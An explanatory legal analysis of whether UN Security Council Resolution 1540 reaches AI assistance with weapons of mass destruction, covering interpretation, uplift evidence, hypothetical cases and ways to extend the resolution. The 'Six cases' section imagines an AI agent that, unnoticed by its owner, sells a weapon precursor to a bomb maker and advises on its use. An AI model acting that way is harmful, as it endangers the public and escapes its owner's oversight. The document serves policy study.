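# Extending UN Security Council Resolution 1540 to AI, or Adopting a Separate Resolution on AI and Weapons of Mass Destruction

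## What does Resolution 1540 require, and why is AI now being linked to it?

Resolution 1540 requires every state to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists, smugglers and anyone else acting without a state's authority. The United Nations Security Council adopted it unanimously on 28 April 2004. The resolution does not mention artificial intelligence (AI), but AI systems can now give technical help to people who want such weapons, and the Council has begun to hear about the problem directly.

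On 23 September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, asked the UN Security Council to start with narrow agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban*, reported that this was the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Amodei worried mainly about misuse, such as bioterrorism, and about models becoming too capable for their developers to control. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio told the same meeting that AI companies themselves admit there are catastrophic risks, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*. Resolution 1540 is already the Council's general rule on weapons of mass destruction and people outside government, so the Council would have to either add the kind of ban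 Amodei wants to that resolution or adopt it separately.

### Why the Council adopted it, and why it binds everyone

Before 2004 the law on weapons of mass destruction consisted mostly of treaties, and a treaty binds only the states that join it. The Stimson Center case study *The Implementation of UN Security Council Resolution 1540* describes a patchwork of agreements with different members and provisions. In 2003 the United States launched a scheme to intercept suspect shipments, but participation was voluntary and by invitation. Meanwhile, private manufacturers, shippers and brokers were supplying goods and knowledge to countries that wanted the weapons. In February 2004 the Pakistani physicist A. Q. Khan confessed on television to running a sales network that had supported other states' nuclear programmes.

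By then a draft resolution was already circulating. President George W. Bush had told the General Assembly in 2003 that the United States would seek one, and the Council's five permanent members argued over the text for months before sharing it with the ten elected members, as the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will recounts in *UN Security Council Resolution 1540*. More than a third of all UN members spoke at an open debate on 22 April 2004, six days before the vote, and some of them disliked the idea of fifteen states writing law for the rest.

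The Council could make law for other states because of Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which deals with threats to the peace. General Assembly resolutions are mostly recommendations, but under Chapter VII the Council can impose duties on all member states, including those that had no seat on the Council and those that objected. It must first find that something threatens international peace and security. In the preamble to *Resolution 1540 (2004)*, it found that the proliferation (the spread) of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and their means of delivery was such a threat. Chatham House, the London policy institute, explained in a briefing later that year that this finding allowed the Council to set binding rules.

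When the Security Council means to require something of states, it "decides" that they shall do it, and the first three paragraphs of Resolution 1540 all use that word. Other paragraphs use softer language. In these, the Council "calls upon" states to draw up national control lists (official lists of goods and technology that need a licence) and to work with industry.

Any new binding text on AI would have to pass a Security Council vote, whether the Council attached it to Resolution 1540 or adopted it separately. According to the United Nations' *Voting System* page, Article 27 of the Charter requires nine of fifteen votes for decisions on non-procedural matters. Any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto such a decision by voting against it, even if the other fourteen members support it. A permanent member that dislikes a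 draft can also abstain and let it pass, provided nine others vote in favour.

### The three duties

Paragraph 1 bars States from giving "any form of support" to non-State actors that try to develop, acquire, manufacture, possess, transport, transfer or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or their means of delivery.

Paragraph 2 requires every state to adopt and enforce laws that forbid any non-State actor to do those same things, in particular for terrorist purposes. The laws must also cover attempts, accomplices and anyone who assists or finances the activity. The Council left the details to national procedures and asked only that the laws be "appropriate" and "effective", terms that governments have interpreted differently. A duty to enforce a prohibition implies punishment, but the Council specified criminal or civil penalties only for breaches of export controls, in paragraph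 3.

Paragraph 3 is the longest, and it deals with things more than with people. States must set up domestic controls to prevent proliferation, including controls over what the resolution calls related materials. They have to:

- account for such items and keep them secure in production, use, storage and transport;
- protect them physically;
- police their borders against illicit trafficking and brokering;
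- control exports, transit and re-export, along with the financing and transport services behind them.

A firm that wants to sell a controlled machine abroad should need a licence, and officials should check who will end up using it.

Paragraphs 1 and 2 apply to non-State actors, but paragraph 3 requires controls to prevent the proliferation of these weapons whoever receives them. It therefore covers an export that would supply another government's weapons programme as well as a sale to a terrorist cell. Official summaries blur this difference. *UN Security Council Resolution 1540*, published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), describes the required measures as preventing proliferation "to non-State actors", words that do not appear in paragraph 3. The wider reading also fits the history, since Khan's customers were states.

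Paragraph 5 sets a different kind of limit by providing that no duty in the resolution may conflict with or alter what states have agreed under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention or the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention. The Council was filling gaps between these treaties.

Three definitions come with the text, and the Council confined them to "the purpose of this resolution only":

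- **Means of delivery** are missiles, rockets and other unmanned systems that can deliver a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon and that are specially designed to do so. An ordinary commercial drone would fail the second half of that test.
- **A non-State actor** is a person or entity not acting under the lawful authority of any state while carrying out activities within the resolution's scope. What counts is the authority behind the act, so a scientist at a government laboratory who sells secrets privately is a non-State actor for that sale.
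- **Related materials** are materials, equipment and technology that could serve the design, development, production or use of these weapons or their means of delivery. They must also fall under a relevant multilateral treaty or arrangement, or appear on a national control list. Usefulness to a weapon maker is not enough by itself.

Whether an AI model, or the advice it produces, fits any of these words is a contested question of interpretation.

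### The 1540 Committee

To monitor how states carry out these duties, the Council created the 1540 Committee, made up of all fifteen Council members and supported by a small Group of Experts. States send the Committee reports on what they have done or plan to do. The first was due within six months of adoption, but here too the Council used "calls upon" rather than "decides", and in 2022 it was still urging some governments to send theirs. The Committee also passes requests for help to states and organisations that can provide it, and it reports to the Council. It cannot punish anyone, and the Stimson Center describes the resolution as taking a collaborative approach and requiring no sanctions. To penalise a state that ignored its duties, the Council would have to take a new decision, which any permanent member could veto.

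The Council first gave the Committee a two-year mandate. It has renewed the mandate several times, most recently in Resolution 2663, which it adopted unanimously on 30 November 2022 and which extends the mandate until 30 November 2032. The United Nations' *Security Council Extends Mandate of Committee Monitoring Nuclear, Biological, Chemical Weapons* (2022) records that the Committee must hold a comprehensive review of states' implementation of Resolution 1540 before December 2027, and another before the mandate ends. Several members raised technology at the meeting. Norway's delegate mentioned rapid advances in science, and India's said that new and emerging technologies were making access to weapons easier. According to the UN's summary, neither singled out AI. The 2027 review will be the first since AI systems gained the abilities that now worry their developers.

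### What AI assistance means

AI assistance here means any form of help from an AI system in designing, making, acquiring or using a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon.

A person with no training can ask a general chatbot why a laboratory procedure keeps failing, get advice, and ask again the next day. Most people who do this are students or hobbyists, but someone planning to make a weapon could want the same help.

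Specialised biological design tools propose proteins that might perform a function the researcher specifies. This is useful to drug developers, but a hostile user could in principle misuse it. The difference between these tools and general-purpose AI models is shrinking. Anthropic (2026) reports in its Transparency Hub, which summarises its safety tests, that it now tests its general-purpose Claude models on designing new proteins from a plain-language description and other requirements. Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 46.0% on that test, and the smaller Claude Sonnet 5 scored 20.2%.

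Unlike a chatbot, which only gives answers, an agent writes and runs code or operates websites to reach a goal. A user could tell one to find suppliers for a list of equipment, compare their terms and place the orders, and then do nothing more until the parcels arrived. This may be the most awkward of the three cases for export control officers, because the user takes so few of the steps.

### How much AI helps

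The best public experiment on novices found that AI helped them less than many people expected. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes an eight-week laboratory study, run from June to August 2025, of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. The participants worked alone on five tasks that together modelled the production of a virus, using a harmless one. The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the ordinary internet and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off.

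Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) finished the core sequence of tasks, a difference that was not statistically significant. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

The smaller measures, however, tended to favor the AI group. It reached more of the intermediate steps (21 of the 22 tracked) and succeeded more often at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), though the difference in cell growing fell just short of statistical significance. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks after the fact and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from a slight hindrance to a 2.6-fold gain.

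The trial is decent evidence against a dramatic effect in mid-2025 but weak evidence against a moderate one. Because so few participants finished, it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core sequence. It also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, where an AI agent might help. The researchers warn against treating the result as a worst case, noting that they did not test newer biology-specific systems or AI connected to automated laboratories. The models they did test are now well over a year old, which is a long time in this field.

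The main public evidence about current models is what developers report about their own products. Anthropic uses two thresholds. A model reaches the lower one if it could significantly help a person with a basic technical background make known chemical or biological weapons. The higher one concerns new weapons. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside assessment, says a model reaches it if it would let a well-resourced team replace the extremely specialised expertise needed to make them.

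Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026 and treats it as having reached the lower threshold, without claiming to be certain that it has. The company said of Claude Mythos 5.1 that it is hard to be fully confident whether any model passes that threshold, so it conservatively assumes the model does and adds matching safeguards, including filters that block dangerous requests in real time. It concluded that Opus 5.5 does not reach the higher threshold. Experts who tested the model found that it struggled to produce new ideas and made scientific errors that users without the right background failed to notice.

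Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Claude Mythos 5.1, which it released the same month to a restricted group of users. Expert testers found that the model was weak at producing new ideas and had poor strategic judgement, so it could not replace scarce human specialists. In the *Claude Fable 5* system card, the safety report for two models released earlier in 2026, Anthropic had already called its finding on new weapons "a much less clear judgment" than before, and said that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced groups.

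A company that assesses the danger of its own product has mixed incentives, one of which is to avoid the costly safeguards and unwelcome attention that follow an admission of danger. The harder problem is that outsiders cannot easily check the result. There are also ambiguous signs that people have tried to use AI to develop biological weapons. In September 2026 The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reported on research that the company had stopped. The intent behind such research is hard to judge because work on a dangerous pathogen can look much the same whether the aim is a vaccine or an attack. In the same article Andy Weber, a former Pentagon official responsible for defence against these weapons, wanted access to such powerful biological tools limited to trusted researchers.

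Almost all of this evidence is about biology. Anthropic's two thresholds also cover chemical weapons but not nuclear ones. For nuclear weapons, the scarcity of fissile material remains an obstacle that advice cannot remove. The evidence for a Council measure on AI and all three kinds of weapon would therefore be much stronger for biological weapons than for chemical or nuclear ones.

None of this evidence shows that anyone has built a weapon of mass destruction with an AI system's help. But the Council did not require that kind of proof in 2004, when it adopted Resolution 1540 in response to the risk, stated in the preamble, that non-State actors "may acquire, develop, traffic in or use" these weapons. By the same reasoning, a model that its own developer treats as able to help a beginner with a known weapon is a fair subject for the Council's attention, even if the developer turns out to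 have been too cautious.

States that want the Security Council to act on AI assistance with weapons of mass destruction have two options. They can try to bring it under Resolution 1540 and the 1540 Committee, either by interpreting the existing text to cover it or by having the Council adopt a supplementary resolution with AI provisions. Or they can ask the Council to adopt a separate resolution on AI, with its own duties and probably its own committee.

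## Does the present text already cover AI help with weapons?

Resolution 1540 already covers a person who knowingly uses AI to help a terrorist get a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon. Paragraph 2 requires every state to prohibit such help and does not limit the ban to particular tools. The text fits AI systems themselves much less well, and it probably does not oblige governments to act against a company whose model helps a weapon maker by accident. Governments or the 1540 Committee might close some of these gaps through reinterpretation, applying the present words to AI without a new Council decision. The scope for this depends on who may interpret the resolution and how broadly its words can be read.

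### Who decides what the resolution means

No court routinely interprets Security Council resolutions. The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, can do so only when a dispute or a request for advice reaches it. In practice, each government interprets Resolution 1540 first, when it writes its own laws. The 1540 Committee then assesses those laws but cannot impose its view. According to the United Nations' *Frequently Asked Questions on Resolution 1540 (2004)*, the Committee does not investigate or prosecute violations. Only the Council could settle a disagreement for all states, by adopting another resolution.

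The International Court of Justice has explained how to read Council resolutions in two advisory opinions, which do not bind states but carry a lot of weight with lawyers. One of them, *Namibia (S.W. Africa) (Advisory Opinion)* (1971), dealt with resolutions against South Africa's occupation of Namibia. The Council had declared South Africa's presence there illegal, but some argued that its resolutions only exhorted other states to respond. The Court replied that a reader must look at the words, the discussions that led to them, the Charter provisions the Council invoked and any other circumstances that help. It held that a paragraph beginning "Calls upon all States" was binding. "Calls upon" can therefore create a binding duty, but Resolution 1540 uses both "decides" and "calls upon", which suggests that the Council meant them differently.

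The International Court of Justice (2010) added to these rules in its opinion on Kosovo's declaration of independence. It held that the ordinary rules for interpreting treaties may give guidance, but that resolutions differ from treaties because a single body adopts them by vote and they can bind states that had no part in writing them. Judges may therefore need to consider what Council members said when they adopted the text, other Council resolutions on the same issue, and the later practice of UN bodies and affected states. They must also decide case by case whom the Council meant to bind.

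The judges then had to decide whether Resolution 1244, which set up an interim UN administration in Kosovo, barred the local leaders from declaring independence. The resolution said nothing about Kosovo's final status. Nineteen days after adopting it, the Council had set explicit conditions for a settlement in Cyprus, and the judges took this as a sign that the Council spells out such restrictions when it wants them. They found the language of Resolution 1244 "at best ambiguous" and concluded that it did not prohibit the declaration.

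The International Court of Justice's Kosovo opinion is a warning against reading new duties on AI into a resolution that does not mention it. But the omission matters less where the Council used general wording. Resolution 1244 had no provision on the question before the Court, whereas Resolution 1540 has one on helping weapon makers, and a chatbot is a new way of giving that help.

The open debate before the vote is another reason for caution. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, recorded that most delegations there agreed that the substance was important but had reservations about the Council making general law. Those reservations do not weaken the resolution's binding force. But the governments that held them accepted a particular wording, and they could fairly complain if the 1540 Committee later read much larger duties into it.

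### "Assist" and "any form of support"

The verb "assist" in paragraph 2 is the best textual basis for applying Resolution 1540 to AI. The paragraph lists it alongside taking part as an accomplice and financing. A chemist who explains a synthesis step to a terrorist over the telephone is assisting, and so is someone who gets the same explanation from a chatbot and passes it on.

A state whose criminal law already forbids help with these weapons in general terms does not need to amend it to mention AI. A state that forbids only particular kinds of help, such as supplying ingredients, would have to amend its law, but Resolution 1540 already required that when it was adopted in 2004. Resolution 1887 (2009), which dealt mainly with nuclear weapons, fits this reading. In its preamble, the UN Security Council recognised that states need to keep "nuclear material or technical assistance" away from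 terrorists, so its members evidently thought that know-how needed guarding as well as material.

However, paragraph 2 places the duty on governments, which must pass and enforce a law. The Council has sometimes made demands directly of groups and their leaders, as the Kosovo opinion noted, but it did not do so in Resolution 1540. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a nerve agent therefore breaks national law, if there is one, but not Resolution 1540.

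The Council also did not specify whether a helper must know what the help is for. The neighbouring word "accomplice" ordinarily implies knowledge, and states need only adopt "appropriate" laws in line with national procedures. On the most natural reading, states must forbid knowing assistance and may choose whether to punish carelessness too. Assistance also requires a forbidden activity to assist. If a user collects instructions from a chatbot and gives them to a friend who has not yet decided to do anything, national rules on attempts and preparation will determine whether anyone has committed a crime.

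Paragraph 1 uses the broader phrase "any form of support", and there is no good reason to exclude an AI model from it. If a government laboratory gave an armed group access to a model for designing toxins, knowing that the group wanted a weapon, the state would be in breach, just as if the laboratory had sent a scientist. The obligation applies to states directly and does not depend on national law.

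But it covers only what states themselves provide. A government does not turn a private company's chatbot into state support by licensing the company, taxing it or buying its services. A government that runs its own public chatbot is a harder case, since a terrorist might be among the users. The phrase "refrain from providing" suggests a choice about whom to support, so answering an unknown user would probably not be a breach. The argument for a breach would be much stronger if officials learned who the user was and left the account open.

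### Two readings of the definitions

Commentators have written less about these verbs than about two terms the resolution defines, "means of delivery" and "related materials". In *New technologies and AI*, Clara Punzi (2024) argues that an autonomous AI system designed to deliver a weapon of mass destruction counts as a means of delivery, so all the resolution's provisions would apply to it. Punzi writes that dual-use AI, which has both peaceful and harmful uses, seems to fall outside the resolution because the provisions concern technology whose specific purpose is to spread these weapons. Punzi calls this an important gap and wants the Council to widen the resolution.

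Beatrice Nicolini, in *Reassessing Non-Proliferation in the Age of Autonomous Systems*, disagrees with Punzi that the resolution partly covers AI. Nicolini argues that AI is a general technology that makes delivery systems work better, but is not itself a delivery system and does not disperse anything. Nor is it "related material", which Nicolini says has always meant things like toxins, chemical precursors and specialised equipment. States have never treated AI as within the resolution's scope. Nicolini concludes that nobody can read the resolution to include AI without a substantial legal amendment.

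On means of delivery, Punzi and Nicolini are partly discussing different objects. A drone built specially to spread a biological agent meets the definition whether software or a person with a remote control steers it, so Punzi's condition that it be autonomous is unnecessary. Nicolini is right that the steering software alone does not meet the definition, because it is not a missile, a rocket or anything similar. A chatbot that explains how to build the drone is even further from the definition. Punzi also discusses the idea that generative AI could itself become a weapon of mass destruction, for instance through political manipulation, but Resolution 1540 deals only with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

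Punzi's argument about dual-use technology does not fit the definition of related materials. The definition of means of delivery includes the words "specially designed", but for related materials the UN Security Council chose the much looser test that an item "could be used" for a weapon. A fermenter that makes vaccines can be related material. The UN's answers to frequently asked questions call related materials that could also serve weapons programmes "dual-use materials", and cite trade in them as one reason why the resolution matters to states without such weapons. AI's many peaceful uses therefore do not exclude it from the definition.

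Nicolini's argument has a different weakness because the definition covers "materials, equipment and technology". In export control, technology commonly means technical information, such as a production method, which a company can send by email. Nicolini's description of what the resolution covers includes technological expertise relevant to these weapons, which is hard to reconcile with a purely physical reading. In Resolution 1977 (2011), which renewed the Committee's mandate, the Security Council also emphasised the need to control intangible transfers of technology and access to information that could be used for these weapons.

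That passage is in the preamble, so it does not impose a duty. The Council was probably describing work that Resolution 1540 already covers, because the same sentence also mentions export controls, proliferation financing and securing sensitive materials, all of which the resolution covers. A sceptic could answer that the Council would not have needed to mention information if it was already covered, but the same argument would wrongly rule out those three items too.

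State practice is relevant under the rules in the Kosovo opinion, but there is little of it. Until recently few governments had any reason to ask whether Resolution 1540 covered AI, so their silence is weak evidence of a shared view. Nicolini's study also deals mainly with AI-enabled weapons, such as the armed drones in Libya's civil war, and expressly sets aside the ways AI could support nuclear, chemical or biological weapons work. The conclusion that most such drones are outside Resolution 1540 is sound, but it does not follow that AI assistance is outside too. The argument from the two definitions does not address the verb "assist".

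Both papers are more convincing when they argue that the present text leaves a gap. The main obstacle to counting AI as "related materials", though, is that the definition requires a treaty, arrangement or national list to cover the item already, rather than AI's dual-use or intangible nature. Nicolini writes that the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary scheme in which governments coordinate export controls on arms and dual-use goods, does not regulate AI algorithms or account for open-source AI. The Missile Technology Control Regime, a similar scheme for missiles and drones, does not address AI explicitly, though some of its categories may indirectly include AI-enhanced navigation.

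### If a state lists model weights

The resolution could also cover AI through national control lists. A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it responds. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model without its developer. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department added the unpublished weights of the most powerful AI models to its export control list, classing them as technology. In May 2025, before companies had to comply, it announced that it would rescind the rule.

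Weights meet the listing half of the definition while they are on a state's list, whatever the government's reason for putting them there, since the definition contains no test of motive. The other half requires that the weights could be used to design, develop, produce or use one of these weapons. That is easy to argue for a model that its own developer treats as able to help a beginner with a known biological weapon, but it would be absurd to argue for a model that sorts photographs.

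The state would then have the duties in paragraph 3 for those weights: making companies account for copies and secure them, protecting the places that hold them, licensing exports and acting against illicit trafficking. Some of these duties suit AI quite well. Requiring a developer to guard its weights against theft, for example, is close to what a government asks of a laboratory that stores a dangerous pathogen. Border control is a poor fit because, as Nicolini points out, software can cross a border instantly without triggering existing means of detection.

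A national control list is best read as creating duties only for the state that wrote it. The definition of related materials refers to "national control lists" without specifying whose, so on a very literal reading, a listing by any state would make an item related material for every state. One government could then create or remove duties for the entire UN membership by editing its own regulations, which the Council can hardly have intended. Paragraph 6 only called on states to develop control lists "when necessary", and the United Nations explains in its answers that the Committee does not endorse or require any list and that each state may adopt the lists it considers appropriate.

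This makes the duty somewhat circular. A government that lists model weights must control them under Resolution 1540, but it presumably listed them because it already wanted to control them, and a government that doesn't want to can leave them off its list. The resolution would add little beyond an international obligation to keep the controls effective for as long as the weights are listed.

The lists kept by multilateral arrangements may have a wider effect. The definition covers technology under "relevant multilateral treaties and arrangements", and the Council did not restrict this to arrangements that a state has joined. If governments added biological design tools to such a list, there would be a decent argument that every state had to control them under paragraph 3. Countries outside the arrangement would probably object to being bound by decisions they had no part in, and they could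 cite the Committee's policy of not requiring any list.

Listing weights would still not cover the most common kind of AI assistance. A person who types questions into a chatbot never receives the weights, which stay on the company's computers. The export controls in paragraph 3 cover services connected with the export of controlled items, such as financing and transport, but answering questions online is not obviously such a service. An answer could be controlled technology if it contained, for example, a production method on a state's control list. Officials would then have to judge individual conversations, and a lot of advice useful to a weapon maker, such as why a culture died or which supplier delivers quickly, would not be on any list.

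### Is an AI company a non-State actor?

The Council defines a "non-State actor" as someone not acting under a state's lawful authority, though most people associate the term with terrorists. It is less clear whether a lawful, registered company acts under that authority simply because the state allows it to operate.

If business registration counted as lawful authority, almost every firm would escape paragraph 2 until a court convicted it of an offence, including the private manufacturers and brokers who worried governments in 2004. It makes more sense to read the definition as requiring authority for the activity in question. A private contractor that maintains nuclear warheads for its government has that authority, so the government does not have to outlaw the contractor's work. A company with a licence to hold a toxin for medical research has authority for the research, but neither it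 nor the contractor has authority to help a terrorist.

The same applies to AI companies. Selling a writing assistant has nothing to do with the resolution, so the question of the company's status does not arise. If its staff knowingly helped a customer make a pathogen more dangerous for an attack, the company would be a non-State actor for that act, even if the rest of its business were respectable. If a government hired the company to test whether a model could give such help, the company would be acting under state authority while doing that work.

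Even under this reading, States do not have to stop supporting AI companies, since paragraph 1 forbids support only to non-State actors that attempt to get or use these weapons. But States do have to make sure that their laws against assistance apply to companies as well as individuals.

### Six cases

Together, these readings give the following results for six ways in which AI could contribute to a weapon.

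| Case | Does the present text cover it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A person knowingly uses a chatbot to help a terrorist make a weapon | Yes | Paragraph 2 requires every state to prohibit assistance, whatever tool the helper uses. |
| A company's safeguards fail through carelessness and a terrorist gets help | Probably not | "Assist" most naturally means knowing help, and paragraph 3 has no clear duty to control unlisted AI. |
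| A developer publishes a model's weights for anyone to download | Only if the developer's state has listed such weights, or an arrangement covers them | Publication to everyone is not knowing help to a particular weapon maker. |
| A firm sells a biological design tool to a suspect buyer | Partly | Paragraph 2 applies if the firm knows of a non-State weapon plan; paragraph 3 applies if the tool is on a relevant list. |
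| An AI agent helps a weapon maker with no human directing it | Mostly not | There may be no person who knowingly assisted, though controls on listed materials still apply. |
| A state's own weapons programme uses AI | Mostly not | Paragraphs 1 and 2 concern non-State actors; other states must still control listed exports to the programme. |

The first case is legally clear but may be hard to prove, because prosecutors would need to show what the helper knew. The chat records might be their best evidence. The resolution also covers a terrorist who asks the chatbot directly, as someone attempting to develop a weapon.

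Carelessness is the most important doubtful case because it is where a government might most want to regulate AI companies. For example, a company might switch off a filter during an update and not notice for a week, during which someone gets detailed help with a toxin. The best argument that the resolution covers this case is that the opening words of paragraph 3 oblige states to establish "domestic controls to prevent the proliferation" of these weapons, "including" controls over related materials. If controls over related materials are only one example, rules on AI safeguards could be another.

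There is a serious objection to reading the opening words as covering anything that might help a weapon maker. The detailed duties that follow are about accounting for, protecting and licensing "such items", and a government could not tell from them what an adequate AI safeguard would be. The Council would also have had little reason to define related materials so carefully if the opening words were that broad. In the preamble, it affirmed that preventing proliferation should not hamper international cooperation in technology for peaceful purposes. A government can reasonably adopt the broad reading at home and present its AI safety law as a way of carrying out Resolution 1540, but it would struggle to show that another country without such a law was in breach.

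This could change, because under the Kosovo opinion the later practice of affected states can count in interpreting a resolution. If many governments passed AI safeguard laws and reported them to the Committee as measures under paragraph 3, and other states did not object, the broad reading would become easier to defend. In 2022 the Council again called on states to take rapid advances in science and technology into account when they carry out the resolution, which gives them some encouragement to pass such laws.

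A developer that publishes a model's weights usually expects some users to misuse them. Anyone can then retrain a copy to remove its refusals, and the developer cannot recall it. But expecting some misuse, as someone who writes a microbiology textbook might, is different from knowingly helping with a particular crime. The developer would be knowingly helping if it released the weights because a group it knew to be planning an attack had asked for them. Listing the weights would help only before release, since no state can account for or secure a file that people all over the world have already copied.

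Whether the resolution covers the sale of the biological design tool depends largely on what "suspect" means. If the firm knows that a private buyer wants a weapon, the sale is assistance and paragraph 2 applies. If the buyer merely has an odd address and no visible laboratory, the resolution requires a licence and an end-user check only if the tool is being exported and is on a relevant list. Many countries also require a licence for unlisted goods when an exporter has reason to suspect a weapons use, but the resolution's definition of related materials does not require this. If the firm keeps the tool on its own servers and sends the buyer only the finished designs, only the designs could be a controlled export.

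The agent case assumes that no human wanted the result. If someone tells an agent to buy equipment for a weapon, that person is responsible, and the software is only the means. But an agent running a chemical brokerage for its owner might, without anyone noticing, sell a precursor to a bomb maker and advise the buyer on how to use it. A literal reader could call the agent itself an "entity" acting without state authority, but that would achieve little, because no court can fine or imprison a program. The owner did not know about the sale and so probably did not assist.

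Resolution 1540 then applies differently to the sale and the advice. If the precursor is on a control list, the brokerage needed a licence to export it no matter who or what took the order, and the state must be able to punish the violation. Because controls on materials do not depend on proving anyone's intentions, they are the part of the resolution that works best for autonomous systems. There may be no one to hold responsible for the advice under the laws that paragraph 2 requires.

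A state programme is outside paragraphs 1 and 2 because its scientists act under their government's authority. That authority has to be "lawful", so one could argue that weapons scientists in a country that has joined the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention are non-State actors, because the country cannot lawfully authorise a biological weapon. The wording allows this reading, but it would turn a resolution about people outside government into a second set of rules for governments. The Council left those rules to the treaties, which paragraph 5 protects. Paragraph 3 still requires a country that has put a design tool on its control list to control the tool's export to another government's weapons laboratory as well as to a private buyer. If that government later shared its weapon with an armed group, it would breach paragraph 1 whether or not AI had helped design the weapon.

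## How could Resolution 1540 be extended, and who would have to agree?

AI assistance could be brought under Resolution 1540 in at least seven ways. The least demanding is for a state to apply its own laws to AI, which requires no other state's agreement. The most demanding is for the Security Council to rewrite the definitions it adopted in 2004. Only a new Council resolution can create a duty for every state, and it needs nine votes and no veto. The 1540 Committee can take several useful steps without creating such a duty, but it works by consensus, so any of its fifteen members can block them.

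The times in this table are rough estimates, based where possible on how long similar steps have taken.

| Step | Who decides | New duty for all states? | Likely time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A state applies its own 1540 laws to AI | Its government or parliament | No | Months to a few years |
| The Committee covers AI in its programme of work, outreach or guidance | All fifteen members, by consensus | No | Months for the programme, two to three years for guidance |
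| The Committee adds AI fields to the 1540 matrix | All fifteen members, by consensus | No | About a year |
| A comprehensive review recommends action on AI | All fifteen members, by consensus | No | Late 2027 at the earliest |
| The Council issues a presidential statement | All fifteen members, by consensus | No | Weeks to months |
| The Council adopts a supplementary resolution | Nine votes and no veto | Yes, if the Council "decides" it | Months to a year or more |
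| The Council rewrites the definitions | Nine votes and no veto | Yes, because existing duties would cover more | Probably a year or more |

### A state acting alone

If a government finds its law against helping weapon makers too narrow, it can amend the law and report the change as a measure under Resolution 1540. It can also describe its AI rules in a voluntary national action plan or send them to the Committee as additional information, which the United Nations says states may do at any time.

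Most governments already have a channel for reporting their AI laws to the 1540 Committee. By March 2026, 185 states had sent a first report and 157 had named an official contact point for the resolution, according to *Non-Proliferation* (2026), a briefing from Security Council Report, an independent organisation that follows the Council. Laura Navalta, who handles the Committee's work at the British mission in New York, told UNODA's *1540er Issue #4* (2026) that the United Kingdom would use the 2027 review to update its whole record with the Committee, working across several departments. Any government that updates its record could include its AI laws.

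Unilateral action is limited because one state's law does not oblige other states to act. Someone trying to build a weapon can use a chatbot hosted in a country with weaker rules, or download a model published there. Unilateral action is therefore most useful in the few countries where the leading developers are based.

### How the Committee reaches decisions

The 1540 Committee often decides by a no-objection procedure, in which a proposal passes if no member objects. Security Council Report says the Committee adopted its 2026 programme of work this way, and that proposals from the Group of Experts go through the same procedure. Under the UN guidelines for a similar procedure in the Counter-Terrorism Committee, a sister body, the chair circulates a proposed decision and members have 48 hours to object, or less if the matter is urgent. If that committee's members cannot reach consensus after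 further consultations, the question goes to the Security Council.

Any of the Council's fifteen members can block even a leaflet of voluntary guidance in the Committee, while only the five permanent members can veto a binding resolution in the Council. An elected member that would lose a Council vote on a new AI duty could therefore still keep AI off the Committee's agenda. A permanent member that would veto such a duty might allow a workshop, because little is at stake. So lighter steps are not always easier to get approved, and which of them is possible depends on who objects and how strongly.

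Members do use this power. In a statement to the Council, apparently from 2023, the UAE Mission to the UN welcomed the adoption of a programme of work after two years of stalemate. The statement also raised the risk that non-State actors could misuse AI to get weapons of mass destruction, so the subject has already come up in these meetings. In 2025 the Committee failed to agree on a programme after six revisions of the draft, Navalta told UNODA. The 2026 programme needed only one draft, partly because areas likely to cause disagreement were deliberately left out.

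That was probably sensible, but it is a poor sign for AI if even one member finds the subject contentious. Navalta listed three priorities for the 2026 programme, none of them about new technology: technical assistance, getting all states to take part, and scheduling events so that they can attend.

The Committee's next programme is due before the end of January 2027, under paragraph 4 of Resolution 2663. A single line committing members to discuss AI assistance would put it on the agenda. Members may not even need that line, since Navalta said the current programme is flexible enough for them to add agenda items or meet informally when new issues come up.

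### Outreach and guidance

Outreach on Resolution 1540 already covers AI, largely through UN offices and universities. In September 2025, British academics and officials met in London to start a project on how new technology affects the resolution (UNODA, *1540 TechHorizon Launched*, 2025). At a follow-up symposium in June 2026, speakers discussed AI, autonomous systems and intangible technology transfers. In May 2026, UNODA also added more material on science and technology to its online course on the resolution, which has had nearly 2,000 users since 2019.

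The *Fourth issue of 1540 Compass* (2025), a journal from the UN's crime and justice research institute (UNICRI), covered AI and non-State actors. UNODA is also seeking partners for an AI tool that would aid export control by helping officials recognise controlled goods.

These events can teach officials what to look for, and some may then propose laws at home. But attendance is voluntary, and no government has to change anything afterwards. The Group of Experts could give the events more weight, but it needs the Committee's approval to take part. According to Security Council Report, the United States complained in November 2025 that one member's opposition had kept the experts away from regional meetings.

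Written guidance from the Committee itself would carry more authority, but it takes years to produce. The Council asked the Committee to consider a technical reference guide in 2011 and encouraged it to develop such guides again in 2022. According to the Committee's meeting log, members discussed format and topics in April 2023 and were still discussing a guide in October 2025. The first guide, on export controls, appeared around the end of that year. At the same pace, a guide on AI begun in January 2027 would appear in the second half of 2029.

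Any technical description of AI models would be badly out of date by then. A guide to legal drafting would last longer. It could show, for instance, how to word a ban on assistance so that it covers help given through any software. States would be free to ignore the guide, because Resolution 2663 describes such guides as documents they "could take into consideration".

### AI fields in the 1540 matrix

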